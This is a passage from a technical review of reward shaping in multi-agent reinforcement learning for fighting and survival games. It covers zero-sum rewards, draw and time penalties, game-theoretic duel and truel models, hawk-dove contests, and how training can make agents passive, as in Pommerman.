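At τ = 0, a hero received the full penalty of 1 for its own death, while at τ = 1 each of the team's five heroes received a penalty of 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, but found that lower values gave the agents a clearer signal early in training, when they were learning to take part in fights. Fanti's teams shared their rewards completely from the start.

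A designer can also reward attacks directly, whether or not they kill anyone. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a research version of a real-time strategy game, gives agents +1 for every valid attack they order and +10 for winning, so ten attacks earn as much as a win, before discounting. The designers chose these weights by hand with very little tuning, and they acknowledge that agents can sometimes earn more from these smaller rewards than from winning outright.

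Not every extra reward changes which strategy is best. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* cites a standard result about rewards of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ scores how promising a situation is, s is the situation before an action and s′ the one after it. Under mild conditions, such rewards can speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. An agent gains when its situation improves but has to pay the gain back if the situation gets worse again. A one-off payment for each kill does not have this form, so it can change what the agent should do. OpenAI Five's rewards were only loosely based on the idea, and its designers note that the guarantee does not apply to them.

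### Making the rewards zero-sum

In Fanti's game, both agents gain from a peaceful step. A designer can remove this shared benefit by subtracting the opponent's reward from the agent's own. OpenAI Five did this for teams by subtracting the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. When an enemy hero died and lost 1 point of reward, the enemy average fell by 0.2, so each of the five opposing heroes gained 0.2.

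With this change, each agent in Fanti's duels would earn 1 − 1 = 0 per step while both are alive, so not fighting would earn them nothing. Under the high rules, the winner of a fight would get 100 for the kill and another 100 from the loser's death penalty, while the loser would get −200. Evenly matched agents could also expect zero from waiting for the end, since each would be equally likely to come out ahead. An agent should then attack whenever its chance of winning is above 50%, however many steps are left. The same threshold applies under the low and medium rules, though very little reward is at stake under the medium rules.

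Agents may still avoid fighting under zero-sum rewards. An agent with less than an even chance of winning does better to wait, and two evenly matched agents have no reason to prefer either fighting or waiting.

An experiment at Ubisoft shows that the change can even make agents more cautious. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020) trained teams to play a skating game in which players carry a ball around a track and try to score. A team can complete extra laps to make its goal worth more points, but it loses all its progress if the other side takes the ball. Whenever one team earned a reward, the other received a penalty, and the researchers tried three penalty sizes.

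When the penalty equaled the other team's reward, the game was zero-sum, and the agents were cautious and defensive and never attempted goals worth several points. With half that penalty, they often attempted such goals and also defended well. With no penalty, they learned to score these goals very quickly but took longer to learn to defend.

This is useful evidence because Iskander and colleagues varied the penalty. It does not carry over directly to survival games, since players in Roller Champions cannot kill each other and get no reward for staying alive. But it shows that zero-sum conversion both removes the shared reward for peace and increases the penalty for failure. In Roller Champions, the second effect evidently mattered more. Iskander and colleagues also mention that enemy teams could end up collaborating when there were no penalties, and that training against older versions of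 the agents helped prevent this.

OpenAI Five offers no comparable evidence. Its published test removed all the intermediate rewards together, so it cannot show what the subtraction did.

*Faynt* (2026) uses zero-sum rewards to train agents in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a game where players fight constantly and each has several lives. Taking a life earns +1 and each percentage point of damage earns +0.01, and an agent loses the same amounts when its opponent does either. Agents earn nothing for time spent alive, so a period without fighting has no reward. Rewards lose half their value with every 4 or 8 seconds of delay, depending on the training run. During one run, the agent's lead over a reference opponent rose from 0.9 to 2.5 lives per minute within about seven hours, and the damage it received fell by more than two thirds within about eleven hours. The agents had already learned to play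 from examples, and there was no comparison run without zero-sum rewards, so these results cannot show how much the reward contributed.

### Penalizing draws

If a zero-sum game ends in a draw when time runs out, and a draw is worth 0, an agent with less than an even chance of winning has every reason to stall. Designers often respond by penalizing draws. Suppose a win is worth W, a loss −W and a draw −d, with T steps left before the time limit. Attacking now beats waiting for a draw when

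p > ½(1 − γ^T × d/W)

A draw penalty lowers the required chance of winning, and its effect is strongest near the time limit.

Several designers have penalized draws in simulated sumo wrestling. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained humanoids and four-legged "ants" to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. The winner got 1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both got −1,000 for a draw. In *CompetEvo* (2024), Huang, Guo and colleagues let the wrestlers' bodies evolve along with their tactics. The winner got 2,000 and the loser −2,000. Both got −1,000 for a draw, because without that penalty they might not learn to be aggressive.

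The table applies the formula to these games and to Gym-μRTS, which gives 0 for a draw. It includes only rewards for the final result.

| Game | Win or loss | Draw | Break-even chance at the time limit | Break-even chance 100 steps earlier, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gym-μRTS* | ±10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sumo, Huang and colleagues | ±2,000 | −1,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sumo, Bansal and colleagues | ±1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0.20 |

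When a draw is penalized as much as a loss, an agent at the time limit can't do worse by attacking. But in the wrestling game designed by Bansal and colleagues, an agent with 500 steps left would need about a 46% chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile, so a distant draw penalty does little to encourage an early attack.

Not all sumo games penalize draws. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for training teams of simulated robots, rewards an agent for pushing an opponent out of the ring, penalizes it for leaving the ring itself, and gives nothing for a draw.

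Huang and colleagues explain why they penalized draws, but do not compare agents trained with and without the penalty. Bansal and colleagues tested a different part of their reward, the small rewards agents received at every step early in training for basic skills such as standing up. They normally phased these out, so that agents trained mostly on the rewards for winning and losing. In the test, some agents kept the step-by-step rewards throughout training.

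In sumo, agents that kept their exploration rewards throughout training learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. Agents whose exploration rewards were phased out beat them by a clear margin, even though both groups faced the same penalty for a draw.

The inequality may explain this. A humanoid received 5 points for each step in which it stood upright, minus small penalties for effort, impact and distance from the centre. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used, standing forever would be worth up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, the same as a win. This is almost the same balance as in Fanti's high-competitiveness game. The parallel is inexact because the wrestlers had a time limit and an ant received only 1 point per step for standing. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a steady reward can make agents neglect a fight, and that removing the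 reward can restore fighting.

### Penalizing time

Fanti rewarded agents for every step they survived. A time penalty instead subtracts reward for every step that a fight remains unresolved. If the penalty is c per step, waiting T steps reduces the discounted return by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which lowers V_peace and makes attacking more attractive.

The time penalty has to be small compared with the drop in reward from losing. If death ends the game, it also stops the time penalty, so a very large time penalty could teach an agent to die quickly.

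The same designers may reward survival time for one skill and penalize it for another. Liu, Cann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*, trained separate networks for separate skills of a computer-controlled character. The networks for fleeing and hiding earned 0.001 per step. The combat network lost 0.001 per step but earned 0.1 for a hit and 1 for a kill. Over a full training episode of 2,000 steps, the time penalty would add up to 2 before discounting, twice the reward for a kill. These were design choices, and they did not test the same skill with the sign reversed.

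*Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) provides slightly more evidence for time penalties. Its agents lost 1 point per step to discourage them from stalling or repeating the same actions in a loop, and the paper reports that experiments showed this penalty was necessary for reasonable behaviour. However, stalling and looping can have causes other than reluctance to fight.

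### Setting aggressiveness through damage

Many fighting games reward each blow in proportion to the damage it does. The designer can then decide how much damage an agent should be willing to take to hurt its opponent.

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, describes FightLadder, a research platform that runs Street Fighter and other commercial fighting games. The simplest reward is +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing, but standard algorithms did not learn to play well from this alone. FightLadder therefore offers a second reward that combines damage dealt, damage received and a bonus or penalty for the result. Users can change the weights of these terms to make an agent more or less aggressive. Ding presents this as a feature of the platform, not as the result of an experiment on different weights.

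*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) compared three styles of agent, trained with different settings for one-on-one fights in the game Blade & Soul, where a match lasts at most three minutes. All three received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus rewards for changes in the two players' health.

| Style | Time penalty per step | Weight on own health to opponent's health | Distance penalty | Average match length |
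|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.008 | 5:5 | 0.002 | 66.6 seconds |
| Balanced | 0.004 | 5:5 | 0.0002 | 91.7 seconds |
| Defensive | 0 | 6:4 | 0 | 179.9 seconds |

The distance penalty grew with the distance between the players, so it encouraged agents to move closer. Under the 6:4 weighting, a defensive agent had to deal one and a half times as much damage as it received before an exchange of blows was worthwhile. Aggressive and balanced agents only had to deal more damage than they received.

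The defensive agents took almost the full three minutes per match on average, while the aggressive agents finished in little more than a third of that time. But Oh and colleagues changed several settings at once, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one mattered. Discounting also weakened the time penalty. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in training, all future penalties together were never worth more than 1.6 points. Without discounting, the aggressive agent would lose 14.4 points over a full match of 1,800 steps, more than it could gain by winning.

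The aggressive agents did best of the three styles against professional players but worst against a computer-controlled opponent. They won 11 of their 12 matches against the professionals, compared with 5 of 12 for the balanced agents and 5 of 10 for the defensive ones. Oh and colleagues attribute this partly to the constant attacks, which gave human players no time to rest. In 1,000 matches against the computer-controlled opponent, which was trained without any of the style settings, the aggressive agents won 59.5%, the balanced agents 63.8% and the defensive agents 63.2%.

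## When not shooting is an equilibrium

The break-even chances worked out so far treat the opponent's behaviour as fixed. But whether an agent should attack depends on how likely the opponent is to attack, and the opponent faces the same decision. Game theorists have studied this problem using models of gunfights in which the players stand still and decide only whether to shoot, and at whom. These models leave out most of what happens in a survival game, but they are simple enough to solve exactly.

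### A duel where peace is possible but fragile

Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, analysed a gunfight with rewards much like those of a survival game. Each turn, two players simultaneously decide whether to shoot. Player 1's shots hit with probability p₁ and player 2's with probability p₂, both strictly between 0 and 1, and any hit kills. Each player earns 1 for every turn it is alive and nothing for a kill. If one player dies, the other keeps earning 1 per turn forever.

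The simplest strategies are stationary, which means that a player has the same chance of shooting in every turn. Call these chances x₁ and x₂. Kehagias normalizes the payoffs by multiplying them by 1 − γ, so that living forever is worth exactly 1. Player 1's expected payoff is then

v₁ = [1 − γ(1 − p₁x₁(1 − p₂x₂))] / [1 − γ(1 − p₁x₁)(1 − p₂x₂)]

A little algebra puts this into a form that is easier to read:

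v₁ = 1 − γp₂x₂ / [1 − γ(1 − p₁x₁)(1 − p₂x₂)]

The fraction is what player 1 loses to the risk of death. If player 2 never shoots, x₂ is 0 and so is the fraction, so player 1 gets 1 whether it shoots or not. If player 2 shoots at all, the fraction shrinks as x₁ grows, so player 1 does best by shooting at every opportunity. Kehagias concludes that there are only two equilibria in stationary strategies, one where both players never shoot and one where both always do.

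The peaceful equilibrium is fragile. Suppose γ is 0.99, both players hit half the time, and player 2 shoots in 10% of turns. Player 1 gets about 0.17 by never shooting and about 0.91 by always shooting. Even if player 2 shoots in only 1% of turns, player 1 gets 0.67 by never shooting and 0.99 by always shooting. Player 2 can make the same calculation, and if both act on it, they both shoot every turn and each get 0.34 instead of the 1 they would get from mutual peace.

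Kehagias compares this with the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual peace is an equilibrium in the duel, unlike mutual silence in the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player gains by killing a harmless opponent. But neither loses by it either, so they have no incentive to keep the peace. Kehagias cites a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that when a player passes, the opponent has no need to shoot back to survive. This is true only if the opponent can count on the player to keep passing.

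Kehagias's duel may help explain why Fanti's low-competitiveness agents attacked so readily. Their rewards worked much like those in the duel, and a kill removed the only other agent that could kill them. Agents act roughly at random at the start of training, so each one faces an opponent that sometimes attacks. In the duel, facing such an opponent is enough to make shooting the better choice. Fanti did not test this explanation, and agents in Fanti's game could also have protected themselves by moving away.

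### Keeping the peace by threatening war

Peace is more stable if players can react to earlier moves. A player with a grim strategy holds fire until its opponent shoots, then shoots every turn for the rest of the game. Kehagias proves that two grim players are in equilibrium for any discount factor.

In the example above, a player who breaks the peace gets one shot before the other fires back. Half the time it hits and the shooter lives on alone, which is worth 1. Half the time it misses and starts a war worth 0.34. On average, breaking the peace is worth about 0.67, a third less than keeping it. The threat of war is also credible, because once one player always shoots, the other's best reply is to do the same.

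However, grim players never forgive a mistake. If each fired by accident in one turn out of a hundred, the peace would have about a 13% chance of lasting 100 turns. Tit-for-tat players are more forgiving. They start by holding fire and then copy their opponent's previous move.

Kehagias also asks whether players can agree on when to fight. If they give enough weight to the future, they can shoot at each other for a set number of turns and then stop. But a plan to hold fire until a certain turn and then start shooting fails, because each player does better by shooting one turn early, while the other is still holding fire. Since each can expect this of the other, both have reason to start earlier still.

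This complicates the earlier estimate that evenly matched agents in Fanti's high-competitiveness game should start fighting about 40 steps before the end, because that estimate gave no advantage to the agent that struck first. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024), in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, study gunfights where players must shoot when their turn comes and only the last survivor wins. In their two-player version, the first shooter's chance of winning is

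p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

This chance is two in three when both players hit half the time. With that advantage, attacking would become worthwhile in the earlier model about 80 steps before the end. An agent that expected an attack at that point would have a reason to attack sooner.

### Adding a reward for killing

Kehagias notes that mutual peace can be worth more than mutual shooting even when players earn something for a kill, as long as γ is close enough to 1.

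But an outcome can be better for both players without being an equilibrium. If the opponent never shoots, any kill reward makes shooting profitable, because the killer collects the reward and keeps earning points for staying alive, so only the threat of retaliation can keep the peace. We can extend Kehagias's equations to find how large the kill reward can be before this threat no longer deters shooting. With γ at 0.99, hit chances of 0.5 and 1 point per turn alive, both players prefer peace to war as long as a kill is worth less than 100 points, but grim strategies deter the first shot only if a kill is worth less than about 40.

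Later in 2023, Kehagias removed the income from survival altogether. In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs* (2023), a player gains a for killing its opponent and loses b for dying, and both get nothing if the game never ends. Always shooting is now the only stationary equilibrium, however large b is. Grim players can still keep the peace if dying is bad enough compared with killing. Write p for a player's own chance of hitting and q for its opponent's. The condition, which must hold for both players, is

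b/a > (p/q) × [1 + q(1 − p)] / (1 − p)

Kehagias finds the same condition for tit-for-tat. If both players' shots hit half the time, the loss from dying must be more than 2.5 times the gain from killing. Fanti's high-competitiveness rules set both the loss and the gain at 100, which would not meet this condition. Any peace under those rules therefore had to depend on the income from staying alive.

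### When a kill ends the game

The survivor in the first duel goes on earning forever. Suppose instead that a kill ends the game for both players. Kehagias does not analyse this variant, but the payoff is easy to derive. Each player earns 1 per turn until somebody hits, so before normalization its expected payoff is

1 / [1 − γ(1 − p₁x₁)(1 − p₂x₂)]

Shooting can only shorten the game, so never shooting is strictly best against an opponent with any fixed chance of shooting. This remains true even if the winner also earns a point for the turn in which it kills its opponent.

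The table gives normalized payoffs under both rules, again with γ at 0.99 and hit chances of 0.5.

| Opponent shoots in | Survivor plays on: hold fire | Survivor plays on: always shoot | Kill ends the game: hold fire | Kill ends the game: always shoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1% of turns | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 10% of turns | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Every turn | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

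When a kill ends the game, both players always receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. Even a player under fire does best not to shoot back, because killing the attacker ends the player's own rewards just as dying would. The two agents in Fanti's medium-competitiveness free-for-alls are in essentially this position.

An inexperienced agent whose opponent attacks occasionally should attack more under the rule that lets the survivor play on, and less under the rule that ends the game after a kill. This matches the difference between Fanti's low and medium free-for-alls, but one training run of each is weak evidence.

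In many games, the survivor keeps playing but is worse off for having fought. *Stabilizing Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007) models a duel in which the players can share a prize or fight over it, and shooting damages the prize. We can add a similar loss to Kehagias's first duel by letting the survivor keep only a fraction s of its income. Shooting is then the better choice only if s is greater than the value of holding fire.

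Against an opponent who never shoots, holding fire is worth 1, so shooting is a mistake if it causes even a small loss of income. If the survivor keeps half its income, a player should hold fire against an opponent who shoots in up to about 2% of turns and shoot at anyone more aggressive. Peace can therefore last despite occasional shots, which matters for learning agents because their policies usually leave some chance of attacking. Mutual shooting is also stable, because holding fire against an opponent who always shoots is worth only 0.02.

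Fanti's high-competitiveness free-for-all is a borderline case, because the reward for the kill that ended the game was about equal to the discounted value of living forever. So when the end of the game is far off, killing a harmless opponent is about as good as living beside it, and killing a dangerous one is better, as in Kehagias's first duel. The penalty for dying makes a dangerous opponent worse to face but doesn't change this pattern. Constant fighting and complete peace would both be equilibria or very close to equilibria, so separate training runs under these rules could plausibly end in either.

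### Why the weakest of three may hold fire

In a three-way gunfight, which game theorists call a truel, holding fire can improve a player's chances of winning even when the only reward is for being the last survivor. In a two-player fight under the same rules, shooting into the air just wastes a chance to eliminate the opponent, as Amengual and Toral point out in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*.

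*Quantum two and three person duels*, by Flitney and Abbott, begins with an ordinary truel. Alice hits a third of the time, Bob hits two thirds of the time and Charles never misses. They shoot in that order until one is left. Bob and Charles should aim at each other, since each is the other's most dangerous rival. If Alice kills Bob with her first shot, Charles kills her on the next turn. If she fires into the air, one of the other two will die before her next turn, and she will have the first shot at the survivor.

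Alice wins about 40% of the time if she fires into the air while both rivals are alive, compared with 31% if she shoots at Charles and 26% if she shoots at Bob. Charles is a perfect shot, but he wins only 22% of the time when Alice fires into the air.

Standing aside is not always the right choice. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the exact condition, which reproduces a result by the game theorist Marc Kilgour. Let the players' hit chances be a > b > c, and let them shoot in order from worst to best. The weakest should fire into the air when

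a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) − b²c − ab(1 − bc) < 0

If the best player never misses, a is 1 and the condition simplifies to

b > (1 − b)²(1 − c)

The weakest player's decision therefore depends mostly on whether the middle player shoots well enough to deal with the strongest. By the simplified condition, the weakest should always fire into the air if the middle player hits more than about 38% of the time, and should help by shooting at the strongest if the middle player hits less than about 32% of the time.

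*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* summarizes Kilgour's finding that, for many combinations of skill, the weakest player has the best chance of surviving. This can happen even when nobody holds fire. Toral and Amengual find that if the next shooter is chosen at random, all three players should shoot at their strongest opponent. Players who hit 100%, 80% and 50% of the time then win about 29%, 35% and 36% of their games, because the two better players aim at each other.

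The number of rounds also matters. Flitney and Abbott note that three players who never miss can end up in a standoff if the rounds are unlimited. Whoever kills first becomes the target of the remaining player, so nobody wants to shoot first and all three survive.

A fixed number of rounds removes this standoff. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study perfect shots who want above all to survive and, after that, to have as few surviving opponents as possible. They show that all three players never survive in equilibrium:

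- **One round, shooting in turn:** The first player usually fires into the air and the second kills the third, who would otherwise be able to shoot without fear of a reply. If both of the others would most like to see the first player dead, only one player survives.
- **Several rounds, shooting in turn:** One player survives, and all the shooting happens in the first two rounds.
- **One round, shooting at once:** At most one player survives.
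- **Several rounds, shooting at once:** Nobody survives. Once two players are left, each does best to fire in every round, so they kill each other.

These players count an opponent's death as a gain in itself, which makes them more aggressive than agents rewarded only for surviving. Bossert and colleagues also find that when the players choose their actions at the same time, it can be stable for all three to hold fire, but only if they can make an enforceable agreement.

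The exact figures do not apply to survival games, where agents usually act at the same time and few attacks kill outright. But a third agent adds a reason for restraint missing from Fanti's two-agent games. An agent that wins a fight may have to face a fresh opponent straight away, so it may gain by letting the other two fight and later facing a single weakened rival.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists have asked a similar question about animals, which often settle disputes without using their most dangerous weapons. The standard model is the hawk-dove game. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, describe two animals competing for a resource of value V. A hawk escalates until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A dove displays but retreats if its opponent escalates. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

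| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If V is greater than C, animals should always escalate. If C is greater, neither pure strategy is stable. A lone hawk among doves wins every contest, while a lone dove among hawks avoids injuries that cost more than the resource is worth. The population settles where both strategies do equally well. If P is the chance that an opponent escalates, this happens when

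P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2

The solution is P = V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker call this an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning no rare alternative can do better once the whole population adopts it.

For example, suppose two agents in a survival game meet at a healing item that adds 20 steps of life, and losing a fight takes away 100. At equilibrium, each agent would escalate 20% of the time, and they would fight in the 4% of meetings where both escalate. Each would gain an average of 8 steps per meeting, less than the 10 they would get if neither ever escalated. Severe injuries therefore make fights rare in this game but don't eliminate them, because agents can gain by escalating when others are reluctant to fight.

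More flexible strategies can reduce fighting further. Maynard Smith and Price found in 1973 that retaliating was stable when the harm from injury outweighed the value of the resource. A retaliator displays unless its opponent escalates, and then fights back, much like a tit-for-tat player in the duel. Gale and Eaves later found that the same game had a second stable outcome, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which escalate but retreat if the opponent also escalates. According to Maynard Smith and Parker, which outcome evolves in a species depends on how its ancestors behaved. Two groups with the same weapons and rewards can therefore end up behaving differently.

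Animals can also avoid fighting by following a convention. If C is greater than V, it is stable for the first animal to find the resource to escalate and for the latecomer to retreat. The opposite convention is also stable. The cue does not have to predict who would win, as long as both animals can tell which role they have. Fanti's agents shared a network but each received its own ID number, which could in principle have served as such a cue, although there is no evidence that it did.

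### When animals fight to the death

Fatal fights are rare among animals. They become more likely when a contest is worth more than everything an animal could expect afterwards. Enquist and Leimar put this into a formula in 1990. As Cronin and Monnin (2010) state it in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, fatal fighting can evolve when

V₀/V < 1 − r

Here V is the value of the contest, V₀ is the value of the future outside it, and r is the relatedness of the contestants, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. Strangers may therefore fight to the death when the contest is worth more to them than their future outside it. Biologists call this the desperado effect.

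Young honeybee queens, for example, fight until one is left, because at most one can inherit the colony and the others have almost no other way to reproduce. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, also describes dangerous fights between male fig wasps. Researchers found more severe injuries in species where fewer females emerged in each fig. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports fatal fights between male worms that breed inside a dead insect. It notes that fatal fighting is more likely when a valuable resource is concentrated in one place and competitors cannot leave.

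Not every animal in a desperate position fights. In the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, a colony that loses its queen may raise several sisters to replace her. The first-born usually takes over, and workers kill the others, who do not resist. Cronin and Monnin explain this by adding the risk d that a fight kills both queens. If two queens are equally good fighters, the one the workers would otherwise kill should refuse to fight when

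d > (1 − r)/(1 + r)

Full sisters in this species have a relatedness of 0.75, so the threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. Above this level of risk, the doomed queen passes on more of her genes by letting her sister live. For strangers, the threshold is 100%, so a doomed queen should always fight.

An agent in a free-for-all gets no credit for an opponent's reward, so its effective relatedness to that opponent is 0, even if they share a network and so resemble clones, which have a relatedness of 1. An ant's genes, by contrast, benefit when her sister reproduces.

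The part of Enquist and Leimar's formula that concerns the future is more useful for survival games. It is consistent with the earlier break-even calculation, in which agents become more willing to fight as the end of the game approaches or if the discount factor is low.

### What the models leave out

Kehagias's players are always within range of each other, so a player facing a dangerous opponent can only shoot or risk holding fire. An agent that can move could instead go out of range, which lowers the opponent's chance of hitting, p₂, to zero. The agent then gets the full value of peace without killing anyone or trusting its opponent. Agents in a survival game may therefore be peaceful because they keep their distance, even when shooting would be the best reply to any opponent within range.

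Grim and tit-for-tat players have to know whether their opponent shot in the previous turn, even if the shot missed. Kehagias's players know everything that has happened so far. Fanti's agents saw only what was in front of them, so an agent might not notice an attack from behind unless it hit. An agent also needs some form of memory to retaliate for an earlier attack.

Even if a game has a peaceful equilibrium, training may not reach it or stay there. In Kehagias's duel, for example, when neither player ever shoots, a small change in one player's behaviour doesn't lower that player's payoff, so nothing pushes the players back to peace if they drift away from it. Training can also settle on behaviour that isn't an equilibrium. An agent that attacks clumsily early in training may stop attacking before it has learned to aim, even if a skilled attack would have earned more reward.

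## How training can teach passivity even when fighting would pay

Agents first estimate the value of attacking when they are worst at it, so they can give up on fighting too soon.

### How agents unlearn attacking

The attacker's chance of winning, p in the attack inequality, depends partly on skills that agents learn only by fighting. Suppose a fight is worthwhile for any agent that wins more than 60% of the time. A practised agent might win 80% of its fights, while one that still moves and attacks at random wins 20%.

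At first, most of the beginner's attacks leave it worse off than the value function predicted, so the update makes attacking less likely. The agent then gets less practice at aiming and escaping, and p stays low. Meanwhile it improves at other things, such as collecting healing items, which gives it more to lose in a fight. Eventually it attacks so rarely that it learns almost nothing more about attacking. Researchers call this policy a local optimum, because small changes make it worse even though a very different policy would do much better.

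A simple calculation shows why agents can find it hard to recover. Suppose an agent can only attack or hold back, and it attacks with probability π. The average policy-gradient push on its preference for attacking is proportional to

π(1 − π) × (value of attacking − value of holding back)

The first part is 0.25 when the agent attacks half the time and about 0.001 when it attacks once in a thousand opportunities. Even if attacking later became as valuable as it was once harmful, the push back towards attacking would be about 250 times weaker than the push away from it had been when the agent attacked half the time.

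PPO's clipping does not prevent an agent from almost ceasing to attack. If every round of training moved the probability as far as the clip allows, an agent could go from attacking 10% of the time to 0.1% in about 21 rounds, and Fanti's agents trained for roughly 610. At 0.1%, with 16,384 steps per round and an opponent within reach in 1% of them, the agent would attack an opponent only about once every six rounds.

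Many training programs add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, so that agents keep trying every action. This helps only if the agent can learn from random attacks that fighting pays. If an attack works only as part of a longer sequence of actions, occasional random attacks will keep failing and the agent will keep learning to avoid them.

### Pommerman and its dangerous bombs

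Most of the evidence for this trap comes from Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman that several groups studied in 2018 and 2019. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, either in a free-for-all or as two teams of two. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still or place a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and kills any agent its flames reach, including the one that placed it. Wooden walls separate the agents at first, so they need bombs to reach and kill their opponents. The game is a draw if no one has won after 800 steps.

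*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game of that name and warned that agents could learn never to use a bomb, because placing bombs correlates strongly with losing, even though agents must use them well to win. Without very large batches and extra intermediate rewards, neither PPO nor deep Q-learning, another common algorithm, learned to play successfully against SimpleAgent, the game's hand-written opponent.

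Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how often an untrained agent would end up in the flames of its own bomb if it moved or stayed still at random for nine steps after placing it. On a typical starting board, the risk was between 38% and 46%, depending on the corner. In the middle of an empty board, the best case, it was 16%. In one narrow corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) possible action sequences was safe.

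Agents usually need several bombs to reach an opponent. If each bomb kills its owner with probability x, the chance that an agent kills itself with one of k bombs is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

With x at 0.4 and k at 8, the agent's chance of dying is about 0.98. Even at the best-case risk of 16% per bomb, it is about 0.75. An agent that survives all eight still gets no reward from the game itself until its opponents are dead.

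The formula describes agents that never improve, so Gao and colleagues also trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved or placed bombs. The agents received small extra rewards for exploring and destroying wood, and a reward of 0.5 for each opponent they killed. After 5,000 training rounds of 80 games each, their success rate was still zero. Retaliation cannot explain the failure, because the opponents never fought back.

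Discounting can reward an agent for playing safe, even though the simulator normally gives −1 for a draw as well as for a loss. *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor, 2019) uses a discount factor of 0.999. At that rate, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.99 if it is ten steps away but only 0.45 at 800 steps, so an agent gains by delaying it. Waiting also gives its opponents time to blow themselves up.

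### Winning without bombs

An agent can learn passivity even if it starts out knowing how to use bombs. Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a network to copy SimpleAgent's moves from 50,000 games. They then trained one copy of it with ordinary PPO for another 100,000 games. This agent, which they named "PPOAgent_Cautious", stopped placing bombs, even to break wooden walls, and so never left its own quarter of the board. It was less likely than SimpleAgent to die by accident, but it won very few games, mostly through an opponent's suicide or its teammate's kills.

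*Automated Gaming Pommerman* (Singh, Dhull and colleagues, 2019), a student project, reports similar behaviour from an agent trained with deep Q-learning. The agent hid in a corner between walls and waited for the others to eliminate themselves. This is weak evidence because it comes from about five games, all of which the agent lost.

Suicides by opponents also confuse learning, because an agent can receive a reward for a win it did nothing to bring about. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, explain that shared team rewards add to the problem. If one agent kills both opponents while its teammate sits in a corner, both are rewarded. If an agent kills one opponent and then kills itself, it still shares the reward if its teammate goes on to win. Training can therefore reinforce suicide as well as laziness.

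Not placing bombs can be good play against a particular opponent. SimpleAgent has a flaw that lets another agent block it diagonally and trap it beside its own bomb. Gao and colleagues write in *Skynet* that it is not difficult to train a network that never places bombs and wins this way, although what it learns does not carry over to other opponents. Such an agent's failure to attack does not show that training went wrong, because passivity works against SimpleAgent.

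The *Skynet* team also made SimpleAgent much stronger by letting it place a bomb only when a kill was certain. Their own agent won about 70% of its games against the original SimpleAgent but only about 10% against this version. Holding back most of the time can therefore be a good strategy in Pommerman, as long as the agent can still attack when a good opportunity comes.

### Getting agents to use their bombs again

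One remedy is to block moves that lead to certain death. Gao and colleagues did this in the exploration study with a program that checked whether the agent could still reach safety after each possible action. With this filter, PPO learned to beat the motionless opponents. The trained agents then won 40% to 43% of their free-for-alls against three SimpleAgents, where an agent of equal strength would win about 25%. This is strong evidence that the risk of suicide had kept PPO from learning, because the game and algorithm were the same with and without the filter.

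Another remedy is to start training against opponents that cannot place bombs, so that they cannot kill themselves and give the agent a win. Gao and colleagues trained *Skynet* first against motionless opponents and then against opponents that moved randomly, avoided explosions and never placed bombs. *Skynet* won about 70% of its games against the first group, but its win rate against the second never reached 20%. Almost all the other games were draws. Even so, *Skynet* came second among the learning agents at a 2018 competition.

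Meisheri and colleagues combined these ideas in a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult training tasks. Their second agent faced motionless opponents, then SimpleAgents without bombs, and finally normal SimpleAgents. They also made the agent's teammate blow itself up at the start of every game, so the agent could not get credit for the teammate's kills. In some training games, a filter blocked suicidal moves or a separate rule broke the agent out of repetitive loops.

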